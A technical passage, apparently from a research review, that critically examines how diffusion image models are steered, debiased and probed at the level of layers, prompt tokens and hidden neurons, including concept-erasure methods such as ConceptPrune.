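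The steering comparison is also hard to interpret. Both sublayers add to the same residual stream, so adding a vector after self-attention is almost the same as adding it after cross-attention, apart from its effect on the cross-attention in between. The difference between 0.085 and 0.365 may therefore come largely from learning a better direction from self-attention, and much less from where the vector is added. Adding the self-attention direction after cross-attention would test this.

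There is better evidence that the choice of depth matters. In SDXL, Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 images for "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70. Steering all layers changed the images much more, with a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.779, compared with 0.893 for the best 20. Steering the random layers changed them least (0.932), so steering those layers more strongly might have closed some of the gap. Some of the images would have shown Obama without steering, so the 51% overstates the effect of steering random layers.

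### Does choosing the layers reduce bias better than other methods?

Zaleska and colleagues claim better debiasing than existing methods. Their main measure is Fairness Discrepancy, the distance between the groups' shares of the generated images and the desired shares, so zero is perfect. For a single prompt with two groups and a target of equal shares, the original model's gender score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and a score of 0.087 corresponds to about 56 to 44.

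| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Fine-tuning (earlier method) | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Direction | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Steering selected self-attention layers | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |

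Steering selected layers ranks third in every column, so the claim is false if "better debiasing" means less bias. DiffLens, which steers learned features in the U-Net's middle block, has about half the discrepancy of layer steering for gender and well under half for age. It also has better image quality, with an FID of 112.8 against 122.1 for gender and 99.2 against 114.9 for age. FID compares generated images with real photographs, and lower is better.

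The results support the narrower claim that selected-layer steering is the only method in the table that makes a large improvement on all three attributes without doing poorly on any of them. Its images also match their prompts slightly better than those of every earlier method, and on race it beats DiffLens on both bias and image quality. Still, the competitors' figures come from the DiffLens paper, and Zaleska and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each scenario, so small differences shouldn't count for much.

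For each batch, the software picks one of the possible outcomes at random and steers towards it. This random choice produces the balance, so steering the layers only needs to make the chosen outcome likely. For age and race, the batches assigned to "adult" or "white" receive no steering, because the model already produces those outcomes most of the time.

The result is also hard to link to how the model handles open prompts. The gender result of 0.087 matches, on all four measures, a run whose probes were trained on explicit prompts such as "photo of a man wearing casual clothes". Probes trained on open prompts gave 0.089 and preserved the original images better. Directions learned from either kind of prompt reduce bias about equally well, although Zaleska and colleagues argue that the model handles stated and unstated attributes by different mechanisms.

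### From removing a concept to saying where it is stored

Localisation studies often move from "changing these blocks removes the concept" to "the concept is stored in these blocks". Written out, the argument needs several premises:

1. Giving these blocks a neutral prompt removes the concept from the image.
2. Giving a neutral prompt to the same number of other blocks mostly leaves it there.
3. The blocks therefore bring the concept into the image.
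4. A block that brings a concept into the image holds the knowledge of what it looks like in its own weights.

Zarei and colleagues provide good evidence that the neutral prompt removes many concepts, but no direct comparison with ordinary blocks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, provide that comparison for another kind of image generator. Their models don't remove noise. They predict an image as a series of grids from coarse to fine, each based on the prompt and the coarser grids before it. The method scores attention in nearly the same way, but for each combination of layer, grid and position, and then gives the top 5% of combinations a neutral prompt. The results for the model Infinity, over 500 prompts, are CLIP scores for the concept and for the background:

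| Where the neutral prompt goes | Concept (lower is better) | Background (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The choice of target matters here. Random targets damage the background surprisingly badly, given that the neutral prompt describes the same background, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. The selected targets are also quite specific to their concept. Those for the same concept overlap by 83.7% between prompts, while those for different concepts overlap by only 4.4%, not far above the 2.6% expected from two random sets of this size.

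This makes it more likely that a similar control would work in a diffusion transformer, but it supports targeting something more specific than whole layers. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Infinity to stop producing nudity, training only selected layers left 96 detections, compared with 75 when they also restricted the grids and positions. Selecting layers alone also did more damage to other images. A block may matter for a concept only at certain times and positions, and averaging over all of them hides this.

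Redundancy makes it hard to infer from a concept's disappearance that the blocks given a neutral prompt are the ones that bring it in. Suppose all 28 blocks of PixArt-alpha contribute equally to every style, and a style becomes visible once its total signal passes some threshold. If Caulfield's style needs more than 86% of the full signal, giving any 4 blocks a neutral prompt removes it. If Van Gogh's style needs only more than 58%, removing it takes 12 blocks. Caulfield's style would then look concentrated and Van Gogh's spread out, although both are spread over the same blocks. Van Gogh's style could plausibly have a low threshold because the training data contain so many pictures in his style that a weak signal is enough.

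The real blocks are unlikely to be equal, but the example shows that $K$ depends on both how the signal is distributed and how much of it the model needs. Giving the concept to only a few blocks and the neutral prompt to the rest would help separate these two factors. If Van Gogh's style appears when only one block receives his name, and this works for many different blocks, the signal is redundant.

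The premise that a block stores the style has the least support, because the block may only pass along information from the prompt. For example, the text encoder could produce a vector for "Van Gogh", a middle block could copy part of it into the residual stream, and later blocks could turn it into swirling strokes. Giving the middle block a neutral prompt would then remove the style, even if that block's weights contained nothing about how Van Gogh painted.

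Editing weights doesn't show where a style is stored either. In 2023, Basu and colleagues removed artists' styles from Stable Diffusion by changing one matrix in the text encoder. The next year, Basu and colleagues removed styles by changing the key and value matrices of a few cross-attention layers in the U-Net. If successful removal showed where a style is stored, the same styles would be stored in both places. It makes more sense to think that information about the style travels from the prompt to the picture and can be blocked at several points along the way.

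A test of storage would need to bypass the chosen blocks' own processing. One could record how a block's contribution changes between "a painting" and "a painting in the style of Van Gogh", average the change over many images and positions to leave only a general signal, and add that signal while generating new images from the neutral prompt. If proper Van Gogh strokes appear, later blocks must be able to produce them, and the chosen block was mostly supplying a label. If nothing recognisable appears, the position-by-position detail in the block's output matters, which would be some evidence that the block does more than pass on the name.

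Where a model handles an attribute can depend on whether the prompt mentions it. In SANA, Zaleska and colleagues gave the prompt "a photo of a woman" to a single cross-attention layer and a prompt about a doctor writing notes to the others, and the doctor changed from a man to a woman. When the prompt doesn't mention gender, the cross-attention layers have no gender information to deliver, so the doctor's gender has to come from the initial noise and the model's learned tendencies. Giving a neutral prompt to the layer that changed the doctor would then do nothing, because the prompt is already neutral.

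## Targeting prompt tokens

Giving a layer a neutral prompt replaces every prompt vector that the layer reads. A token target instead limits the intervention to a set of positions in the prompt, such as the position of "horse". The intervention can change the vectors at those positions, the keys and values computed from those vectors, or the attention weights that the positions receive.

### Words, tokens and contextual vectors

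An intervention on a word normally acts on one or more vectors. T5, the main text encoder in FLUX, splits "pelican" into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an", so targeting the word means targeting three positions. These vectors, like those from Wan's encoder, also depend on the rest of the prompt, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

In the T5 encoder, a token's vector can depend on the words on both sides of it. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion and the Gemma encoder in SANA are causal, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a black hat", all three encoders can include information about "black" in the vector for "hat", but only T5 can include information about "hat" in the vector for "black".

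Deleting a word from the prompt has a different effect from removing its vector. For the prompt "a pool by a table", FLUX may draw a pool table, and the vector for "pool" alone is enough to produce one. If the user deletes "by a table", the encoder computes a new vector for "pool" from the shorter prompt. If a hook instead replaces the vector for "table" after encoding, the vector for "pool" doesn't change, and FLUX may well still draw a pool table.

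### Keeping or replacing single vectors

The pool example comes from Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, who tested what single vectors contribute to an image. They encode the full prompt, keep the vectors at a chosen set of positions $S$, and replace the rest:

$$\tilde{t}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector from the prompt and $p_i$ is the vector at the same position in a prompt made only of padding. The denoiser generates an image from this mixture, and a vision-language model checks what the image contains. The main results cover 3,891 words and fixed expressions from 1,053 prompts in FLUX-schnell, a few-step version of FLUX.

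In 89% of cases, at least one token could produce the whole item by itself. For "pelican" that token was "lic", and for "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge" it was "Gate". Among items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens could not produce the item by themselves.

Those weaker tokens also seem largely redundant. Kaplan and colleagues replaced all of them in 339 prompts and kept the other tokens. Of the prompts that had worked before, 98.9% still worked, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. The evidence for an improvement is weaker than the evidence for redundancy, because the difference is about 12 prompts and there was no comparison that replaced equally many random tokens. The experiment also doesn't show whether "lic" is necessary, since "pe" and "an" might produce a pelican together even though neither can alone.

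To look for leakage between words, they compared images generated from an item's vectors when the item was encoded within the full prompt and when it was encoded alone. If a second item from the prompt appeared only in the full-prompt image, information about it had entered the vectors during encoding. This happened in 10.7% of 15,950 pairs. It did not happen with "a green dog", where the vector for "dog" produced no sign of green. Some of this mixing is harmless, as when "man" takes on the age from "old man". When they excluded pairs that belong together visually, the rate was 6.5%. In SANA, which has a causal encoder, the rate before this exclusion was 17%.

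Leakage matters most when it changes a word's meaning. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX draws a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues encoded "standing zebra" separately and used the resulting vectors in place of those for the same words in the full prompt. On 110 prompts chosen because models tend to misread them in this way, this reduced the error rate from 94% to 14% in FLUX-schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX-dev. RAG-Diffusion, which restricts attention for each item to a box in the picture, reduced it only to 43% and 39%. The improvement from replacing the vectors is good evidence that the error was in the text vectors and not in the denoiser.

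Single words were much weaker in SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP: 55% of items had no token that could produce them on its own. Keeping only one word's vector also means discarding CLIP's end-of-text token, which holds most of the prompt's information.

### Padding and end-of-text tokens

Text encoders usually handle a fixed number of positions, 77 in SDXL and 512 in FLUX, and fill the unused ones with padding tokens. CLIP also places a start token before the prompt and an end-of-text token after it. Because CLIP is causal, the start token has the same vector for every prompt, while the end token's vector can depend on every word. CLIP's training matches the end token's vector to that of the corresponding image, so the end token works as a summary of the prompt.

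*Padding Tone* (2025) reports that when Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL received only the end token, their images had CLIP scores of 0.31 and 0.30, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the full prompts. These scores may overstate the end token's contribution, since a CLIP score compares the image with the same kind of summary vector as the end token's. When Kaplan and colleagues instead used a vision-language model as the judge, 62% of SDXL-Turbo's images from the end token matched the prompt, compared with 73% from the full prompt. This gap is larger, but the end token still accounts for most of the content.

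In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens within 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "A blue bird" and "A brown chair". The images mostly followed the prompt that supplied the end token, especially in their shapes, though the words of the other prompt also had some effect. Replacing only the vector for "bird" in such a model therefore leaves information about the bird in the end token.

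Whether ordinary padding matters depends on how the developers trained the encoder. *Padding Tone* covers six models, with 500 prompts and ten seeds per prompt. Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL and FLUX use existing encoders with frozen weights. Replacing the padding vectors with those from an empty prompt left their CLIP scores almost unchanged, and the padding vectors alone scored little better than an empty prompt. In the other two models, the developers had trained the encoder on image generation, and the padding held much of the prompt's content. In one of them, based on the language model LLaMA, the padding alone scored higher than the words alone. Most of the content was in the padding closest to the words. The first fifth of the padding scored 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

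*STEDiff* (2026) cites earlier studies that concluded instead that padding is crucial to image quality and so entangled that no concept can be changed in isolation. The disagreement may come from which token is used as padding. *STEDiff* concerns encoders that pad with extra copies of the end token, which come after the words and can draw on all of them. It helps to check which token a model uses as padding before targeting a word.

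### Scaling one token's attention weight

Suppose a latent position gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an experimenter wants to remove the first token. Setting its weight to 0 after the softmax leaves 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5. Renormalising, which means dividing each weight by that sum, gives 0.6 and 0.4.

Changing the score before the softmax renormalises automatically. If token $j$ has the score $s_j$, its weight is $a = e^{s_j}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{s_k}$ over all tokens. Adding $\ln c$ to the score multiplies $e^{s_j}$ by $c$, so $Z$ grows by $(c-1)e^{s_j}$. Dividing the top and bottom by $Z$ gives the new weight:

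$$a' = \frac{c\,e^{s_j}}{Z + (c-1)\,e^{s_j}} = \frac{c\,a}{1+(c-1)\,a}$$

Doubling a weight of 0.5 therefore gives 1/1.5, or 0.67, and every other weight shrinks by the same factor of 1.5.

| Change to the first token | New weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 |
| × 0 after the softmax | 0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| × 0, renormalised | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 |
| × 2 after the softmax | 1, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.5 |
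| × 2, renormalised | 0.67, 0.2, 0.13 | 1 |

The two versions have different effects on the output $o$ of an attention head, the weighted sum of the value vectors. With $v$ for the target token's value, they are

$$o'_{\text{plain}} = o + (c-1)\,a\,v, \qquad o'_{\text{renorm}} = o + \frac{(c-1)\,a}{1+(c-1)\,a}\,(v - o)$$

Plain scaling adds or subtracts some of $v$ and leaves the other tokens' contributions alone. Its effect has no upper limit, so a large $c$ can produce an output far larger than the later layers normally receive. Renormalised scaling moves the output towards $v$ or away from it. The result is still an average, so it can't be longer than the longest value vector. If all the value vectors were identical, plain scaling would halve the output at $c=0$ and enlarge it by half at $c=2$, while renormalised scaling would change nothing. In practice, value vectors can partly cancel,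 so removing a token sometimes makes the output longer.

Plain scaling can change the size of the sublayer's output, so a change in the picture may come from that rather than from the word. Wan is vulnerable to this because its cross-attention has no gate to reduce the output. With renormalised scaling, removing one word strengthens the others, so new details may come from them.

Renormalisation makes little difference when the target has little weight. If a word has a weight of 0.02, doubling it gives 0.04 without renormalisation and 0.039 with it. But Yi and colleagues found that the start token in Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives more than 0.9 of the attention on average, although it carries no information about the prompt. Removing that token and renormalising would therefore raise the weights of all the words at least tenfold.

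Filler can take up attention in a similar way. In a softmax, $n$ identical tokens act like one token whose score is higher by $\ln n$. Wan has about 500 identical filler vectors, which makes the increase 6.2. A word with the same score as each filler token gets only 0.2% of the weight. Alibaba trained Wan with this filler, so the model has presumably learned to give the filler low scores. If the filler still takes a large share of the attention, that may be one reason single tokens have weak effects in Wan.

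Multiplying the token's prompt vector by $c$ is a different operation, because it scales the key as well as the value. Unless the model normalises its keys, this also multiplies the token's attention score by $c$, so a token with a negative score loses attention weight when $c$ is 2.

### Editing with Prompt-to-Prompt

Most later work on token targets builds on *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* by Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022). They wanted to change one word of a prompt without changing the whole picture. Keeping the same seed isn't enough, because "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake" can still produce quite different compositions.

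Hertz and colleagues run both prompts in parallel from the same noise. At each step, they copy the attention maps from the "lemon cake" run into the "pumpkin cake" run, but keep the values from the new prompt. Positions that read from "lemon" now read from "pumpkin" with the same weights, so the cake changes flavour but keeps its shape. Copying at every step can be too restrictive. When they did this while changing "bicycle" to "car", they got another bicycle, so they let the user stop copying partway through.

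To add a phrase, the software copies the maps only for the words that both prompts share. If the new prompt keeps all the old words, their copied weights already sum to about 1 and the new words' weights are added to that, so this edit resembles plain scaling. Another edit, reweighting, multiplies one word's map by a number from −2 to 2 and leaves the others unchanged. Hertz and colleagues use it as a slider, for example to vary the amount of snow in "snowy mountain". Negative factors subtract the word's value, which no change to the softmax scores could do.

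These experiments are a form of patching, and they support the idea that attention maps are enough to preserve an image's layout. They don't show that a single word's map is enough, because a word swap copies the maps of every token, and these maps come from queries that already reflect the original image. The "butterfly" example is more specific, since copying the maps for that word alone preserved the butterfly while the rest of the scene changed. The evidence consists of example images, without a count of how often the edit fails.

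The technique is still in use. *Don't Forget your Inverse DDIM for Image Editing* (2025) copies the map of the changed token during roughly the first 20% of the steps. The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes Video-P2P, which extends word swapping to video.

### Strengthening a neglected subject

Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out one of the things in a prompt, such as the dog in "a horse and a dog". The remedy that Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, proposed starts from the idea that a subject needs at least one place in the picture that attends strongly to its token. They average the maps from all heads and layers on the 16 × 16 grid, drop the start token, and apply a new softmax to the remaining weights. With $A_p^s$ for the resulting weight of subject $s$ at position $p$, the loss is

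$$\mathcal{L} = \max_s\Big(1 - \max_p A_p^s\Big)$$

The outer maximum selects the most neglected subject. The software then changes the latent by a small gradient step, $x_t' = x_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}$, and continues denoising from there. It does this during the first 25 of 50 steps. At three of those steps it repeats the update until every subject reaches a minimum, which rises from 0.05 to 0.8. (These values refer to the weights after the new softmax, so 0.8 does not mean 80% of the model's actual attention.)

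In a study with 65 people, Attend-and-Excite got 90.7% of the votes for prompts with two animals. Plain Stable Diffusion got 2.3%, and two other methods got the rest. For the other two kinds of prompt, Attend-and-Excite got about 77%.

This intervention changes the latent, and with it the queries for every token. The chosen token only determines the loss, though people often describe the method as strengthening that token. The method's success therefore doesn't show that a higher weight on "dog" would produce a dog. The gradient may have added faint dog-like features to the latent, which would both increase attention to "dog" and later develop into a dog.

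### Reading the maps with DAAM

Attention maps can also be used to describe a finished generation without editing it. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents DAAM, a method that enlarges a word's attention maps to the size of the image and sums them over all heads, layers and diffusion steps. To outline an object, DAAM keeps the pixels where the summed map reaches a set fraction of its highest value.

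Tang and colleagues tested these outlines on 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with randomly swapped nouns. They also outlined the objects by hand and measured how much each pair of outlines overlapped, as a share of their combined area. With a threshold of 40%, the average overlap was 61% for ordinary captions and 58% for the swapped ones. A mask over the whole image scored about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained for segmentation, scored about 71%.

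For words without clear outlines, such as "running", people rated the maps. Maps for adjectives, verbs and nouns averaged close to "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were nearer "fair". The study excluded words that any of three raters considered too abstract, so these ratings provide little evidence about words like "the".

DAAM gives every head equal weight in the sum. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead uses scores that show which heads respond most strongly to a given kind of concept.

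### Token targets in joint attention

In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the vector at the position of "car" changes from block to block. Replacing it before the first block prevents every block from using the word at that position. If it is replaced before block 10, information from "car" could already have reached the image and the other text tokens in the first nine blocks. The replacement also removes any information the vector has gained from the image in those blocks. As with the neutral prompts that Zarei and colleagues gave to chosen FLUX blocks, the altered vector then passes to later blocks unless the software restores the original.

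In FLUX, padding tokens contain almost no information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder, but their content changes during image generation. In a second experiment, *Padding Tone* kept either the word vectors or the padding vectors and replaced the rest before every attention block at every step. The padding alone produced images with a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for an empty one. The words alone also scored 0.33, so the padding seems to affect an image's look more than its subject. The padding vectors came from processing the full prompt, where they could take in information from the partly formed image as well as the words, so they may partly encode that image.

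The shared attention map offers more ways to target a token than a cross-attention map does, because its rows include text tokens as well as image positions. Zeroing the weights from image positions to "car" blocks the direct path, but other text tokens can still attend to "car" and pass its information on to the image positions. To block the word's influence completely, one also has to change the rows for the text tokens.

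Scaling a token's attention weight also has a different effect from scaling its vector. For example, an image position might put a weight of 0.1 on "car", 0.1 on the rest of the text and 0.8 on the image. Doubling the weight on "car" and renormalising gives 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73, so most of the added weight comes from the image. Doubling the vector for "car" at the start of a block barely changes its keys and values there, because the block normalises its input first.

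*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) locates concepts in a FLUX image without editing the prompt. The user lists concepts such as "dragon" and "sky", which need not be in the prompt. T5 turns each into a vector, and these concept tokens pass through the same blocks as the prompt tokens, using the same weights. The concept tokens attend to the image and to each other, but the image and prompt tokens do not attend to them, so adding them does not change the picture.

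The maps come from the outputs of attention instead of its weights. With $o_x$ for the outputs at the image positions and $o_c$ for those of the concept tokens, the map in one block is

$$\phi = \text{softmax}(o_x\, o_c^{\top})$$

which Helbling and colleagues average over blocks. They report better segmentation than 11 other methods that need no extra training, including DAAM. Since the softmax appears to run over the listed concepts, each map is relative to the others in the list. A position that resembles neither "dragon" nor "sky" still has to divide its score between them, and a single concept would get a score of 1 everywhere.

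### Does a token's map show where the word acts?

A map for "horse" can be read as the area where the word "horse" affects the picture. This reading works reasonably well for many nouns, as DAAM's overlap scores and the preserved butterfly suggest. It also works for adjectives, though less obviously. Tang and colleagues found that an adjective's map extends far beyond the noun. When they changed only the adjective and kept the layout fixed, the whole image changed, as the broad map would suggest.

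An accurate map shows that the model can match a word to an object, but not that the word affected the image. ConceptAttention's concept tokens have no effect on the image by design, yet their maps locate objects better than DAAM's do. Helbling and colleagues also tested these methods on real photographs, where DAAM still reached an overlap of 65% on one dataset. The word "horse" can't have produced the horse in a photograph that already existed.

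Conversely, a word can have a map when its object is missing from the picture. In one of Chefer and colleagues' examples, Stable Diffusion draws the cat from the prompt but omits the frog, and the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant parts of the picture. DAAM's threshold would not reveal the omission, because it is a fraction of the map's own maximum, so even a word with tiny weights everywhere gets a highlighted region. High weights can also mislead. Chefer and colleagues found that a single patch could attend strongly to a subject when the picture contained only something like part of its silhouette, so they smooth the maps.

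A good map can also point to the wrong token. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the map for "bird" may fit the bird perfectly even though the end token supplies most of the bird's shape. Leakage causes a different error: if the map for "zebra" fits a zebra crossing, it correctly shows where the model uses that token's vector, but the vector no longer means what the user wrote.

Even a map that correctly showed which image positions attend directly to "horse" would miss indirect effects, because self-attention carries information from those positions to the rest of the picture. Attention weights also ignore the length of the value vector, which Zarei and colleagues' contribution score includes.

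The direct test is to replace the token's vector and see where the image changes. Tang and colleagues decided against perturbing the input because even small changes gave them very different images. Comparing predictions at a single step would avoid most of that problem. From the same latent $x_t$, one runs the network with the prompt $c$ and with a version $c_{-j}$ in which a padding vector replaces token $j$, and measures the difference at each position $p$:

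$$e_p = \big\lVert u(x_t, c, t)_p - u(x_t, c_{-j}, t)_p \big\rVert$$

This includes indirect effects within the step, and the latent cannot drift towards another composition. If $e_p$ is large where the attention map is bright and small elsewhere, the usual reading of the map holds at that noise level. In a model with CLIP, repeating the measurement for the end token would be informative. If the end token has a much larger effect than "bird" inside the bird's outline, the map for "bird" shows where the bird is but not which token caused it to appear there.

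## Targeting individual hidden neurons

A neuron target limits an intervention to chosen entries of a feed-forward network's hidden layer (the factor $d_i$ in the mask formula). Researchers have used very small neuron targets to look for the parts of a model that produce a style, an object or a person. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "neuron" has at least four different meanings in this work.

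### What one neuron adds

With $w_k$ for column $k$ of the output matrix $W_2$, the feed-forward formula splits into one term per neuron:

$$\text{FFN}(z) = b_2 + \sum_k h_k\, w_k$$

Neuron $k$ adds the fixed vector $w_k$, multiplied by its activation $h_k$. Multiplying that activation by $\alpha$ therefore changes the output by

$$\Delta = (\alpha - 1)\,h_k\,w_k$$

Take a toy network with a residual stream of two numbers, three hidden neurons and no biases:

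$$z = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

$W_1 z$ is (3, −1, 1), and GELU turns this into activations of about (3.00, −0.16, 0.84). The output is the sum of 3.00 × (1, 0), −0.16 × (0, 1) and 0.84 × (−1, 2), which is (2.16, 1.52).

| Intervention | Change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (2.16, 1.52) |
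| Neuron 3 × 0 | (0.84, −1.68) | (3.00, −0.16) |
| Neuron 3 × 3 | (−1.68, 3.36) | (0.48, 4.88) |
| Neuron 2 × 3 | (0, −0.32) | (2.16, 1.20) |

Neuron 3 always pushes along the line through (−1, 2), and only the amount varies with the prompt, position and step. In Wan, the gate $g_2$ then scales each entry by an amount that depends on the noise level, so a neuron's push can point in a somewhat different direction at step 45 than at step 5. Neuron 2's activation is nearly zero here, so tripling it does little. To find out how later layers respond to the direction of a neuron like this, one has to add a constant to its activation instead of multiplying it.

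The formula is exact only for this one sublayer. Doubling $\Delta$ need not double the visible effect on the picture.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a variant called GEGLU, in which each hidden activation is the product of two linear projections of $z$, only one of which passes through GELU. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, but a GEGLU activation can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector. A neuron may therefore have quite different effects where its activation is positive and where it is negative, and tripling the activation strengthens both.

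### Why a neuron's number means nothing

Suppose we exchange neurons 1 and 3 in the toy network by swapping the first and third rows of $W_1$ and the first and third columns of $W_2$. The output is the same three terms in a different order, so it doesn't change. For any reordering, written as a permutation matrix $P$,

$$W_2 P^{\top}\,\text{GELU}\big(P(W_1 z + b_1)\big) = W_2 P^{\top} P\,\text{GELU}(W_1 z + b_1) = W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 z + b_1)$$

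The first equality holds because GELU acts on each entry separately, and the second because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. A layer with 8,960 neurons has 8,960! orderings, all of which compute the same function. Training usually starts from random weights, and the update rule doesn't depend on a neuron's index, so related neurons don't tend to end up side by side.

Neurons 2,000 to 2,999 in a block of the small Wan model are thus an arbitrary 11% of the layer. If 50 neurons in the block mattered for horses, we would expect five or six of them in that range, and five or six in the range from 5,000 to 5,999. Two ranges can still have different effects, because a few very active neurons may happen to fall in one of them. Bending a band of neurons in Wan gives a result that is repeatable with those weights but applies to one random sample of neurons. An experimenter would learn more by ranking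 the neurons by how strongly they respond to a concept and then bending a range from the ranked list.

We can reorder hidden neurons, along with their weights, without changing the network's function, but we can't freely mix them. If we replaced neurons 1 and 2 with their sum and difference, GELU would act on different numbers and the function would change. Single neurons therefore have some special status in the hidden layer. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that nonlinear functions such as GELU somewhat encourage networks to concentrate meaning in single neurons, although many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

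### Four things called neurons

So far, "hidden neuron" has meant one entry of $h$. The "skilled neurons" that *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) looks for are instead single weights in the matrix $W_2$. The "concept neurons" in *Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) are single parameters of the matrices that compute attention keys and values. "Neuron" sometimes also means a channel of the residual stream, which is one of the numbers in the running vector. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) studies these and calls them channels, which is clearer.

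The numbers below are for one block of the small Wan model.

| Unit | How many | What setting it to zero removes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron $k$ | 8,960 | Everything neuron $k$ adds to the residual stream |
| Weight in row $i$, column $k$ of $W_2$ | 13.8 million | What neuron $k$ adds to channel $i$ |
| Key or value parameter in cross-attention | 4.7 million | The influence of one entry of the prompt vectors on one entry of the keys or values |
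| Residual channel $i$ | 1,536 | Everything that all earlier sublayers have added to channel $i$ |

Switching off one hidden neuron has the same effect as deleting a whole column of $W_2$, which contains 1,536 weights. Switching off 20 neurons can therefore have no noticeable effect or ruin the image.

Some papers use "neuron" in still other ways. *OrthoEraser* (2026) uses it for the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a whole linear module, with all its weights, as one "Unit Neuron".

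### Pruning the weights for a concept

ConceptPrune removes a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by deleting weights. Strictly speaking this is an edit to the model and not an intervention on a run, but the method chooses its weights by looking at hidden activations. For Van Gogh's style it works as follows:

1. Generate images from target prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and reference prompts such as "a cat", starting from the same seed.
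2. At each step, record the activations $H_k$ of every hidden neuron $k$ at all positions and for all prompts, in each of the 16 feed-forward networks.
3. Score every weight in $W_2$ by its size times the length of that list of activations: $S_{ik} = |W_2[i,k]| \cdot \lVert H_k \rVert_2$.
4. Mark a weight if its score on the target prompts is in the top 2% of its row and is also higher than its score on the reference prompts.
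5. Pool the marks from roughly the first 10 of 50 steps and set every marked weight to zero.

The score comes from Wanda, a method for making language models smaller. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores because removing them harms the model least, while ConceptPrune deletes weights whose scores are among the highest.

Since $|W_2[i,k]|$ is the same for both sets of prompts, the comparison in step 4 only checks whether hidden neuron $k$ is more active with Van Gogh than without, not by how much. For example, neuron 1 in the toy network might have an activation length of 3.0 with the style and 2.9 without it, while neuron 3 has 0.8 and 0.1. In the first row of $W_2$, their scores with the style are 3.0 and 0.8. If the method can mark only one weight in the row, it deletes the one for neuron 1, which hardly responds to the style, and keeps the one for neuron 3, which is eight times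 as active when the prompt mentions the style.

Chavhan and colleagues tested the method on five artists, with 50 prompts for each, and compared it with four earlier ways of erasing concepts. Three of these use fine-tuning, and the fourth, UCE, calculates new attention weights with a formula. If the erasure works, the images' CLIP similarity to prompts that name the artist should fall. On 30,000 ordinary captions, FID should stay low and CLIP similarity high.

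| Method | Similarity, artist prompts | FID, ordinary captions | Similarity, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.4 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 28.4 | 20.9 | 29.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 16.9 | 29.9 |

ConceptPrune erases styles most thoroughly, but it raises FID by 2.4, twice as much as UCE does. Its images also match ordinary captions less well than those of any other method except Forget-Me-Not.

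The method did better with objects. After Chavhan and colleagues erased one of ten classes, such as parachutes or churches, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images on average. It recognised the other nine classes about 80% of the time, similar to UCE's result. They don't give the original model's accuracy, so it is hard to know how many of the failures in the other 20% were caused by the erasure. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed a few related breeds.

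On a set of 4,703 prompts, the method reduced the number of explicit images from 796 to 47. But when Chavhan and colleagues ran an attack that searches for prompts to bring nudity back, it succeeded 64.8% of the time. The remaining weights evidently still held much of what the model needs to draw naked people. The same attack rarely recovered Van Gogh's style (2% by the strict measure), so that style may depend more heavily on the deleted weights.

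### How small is 0.12%?

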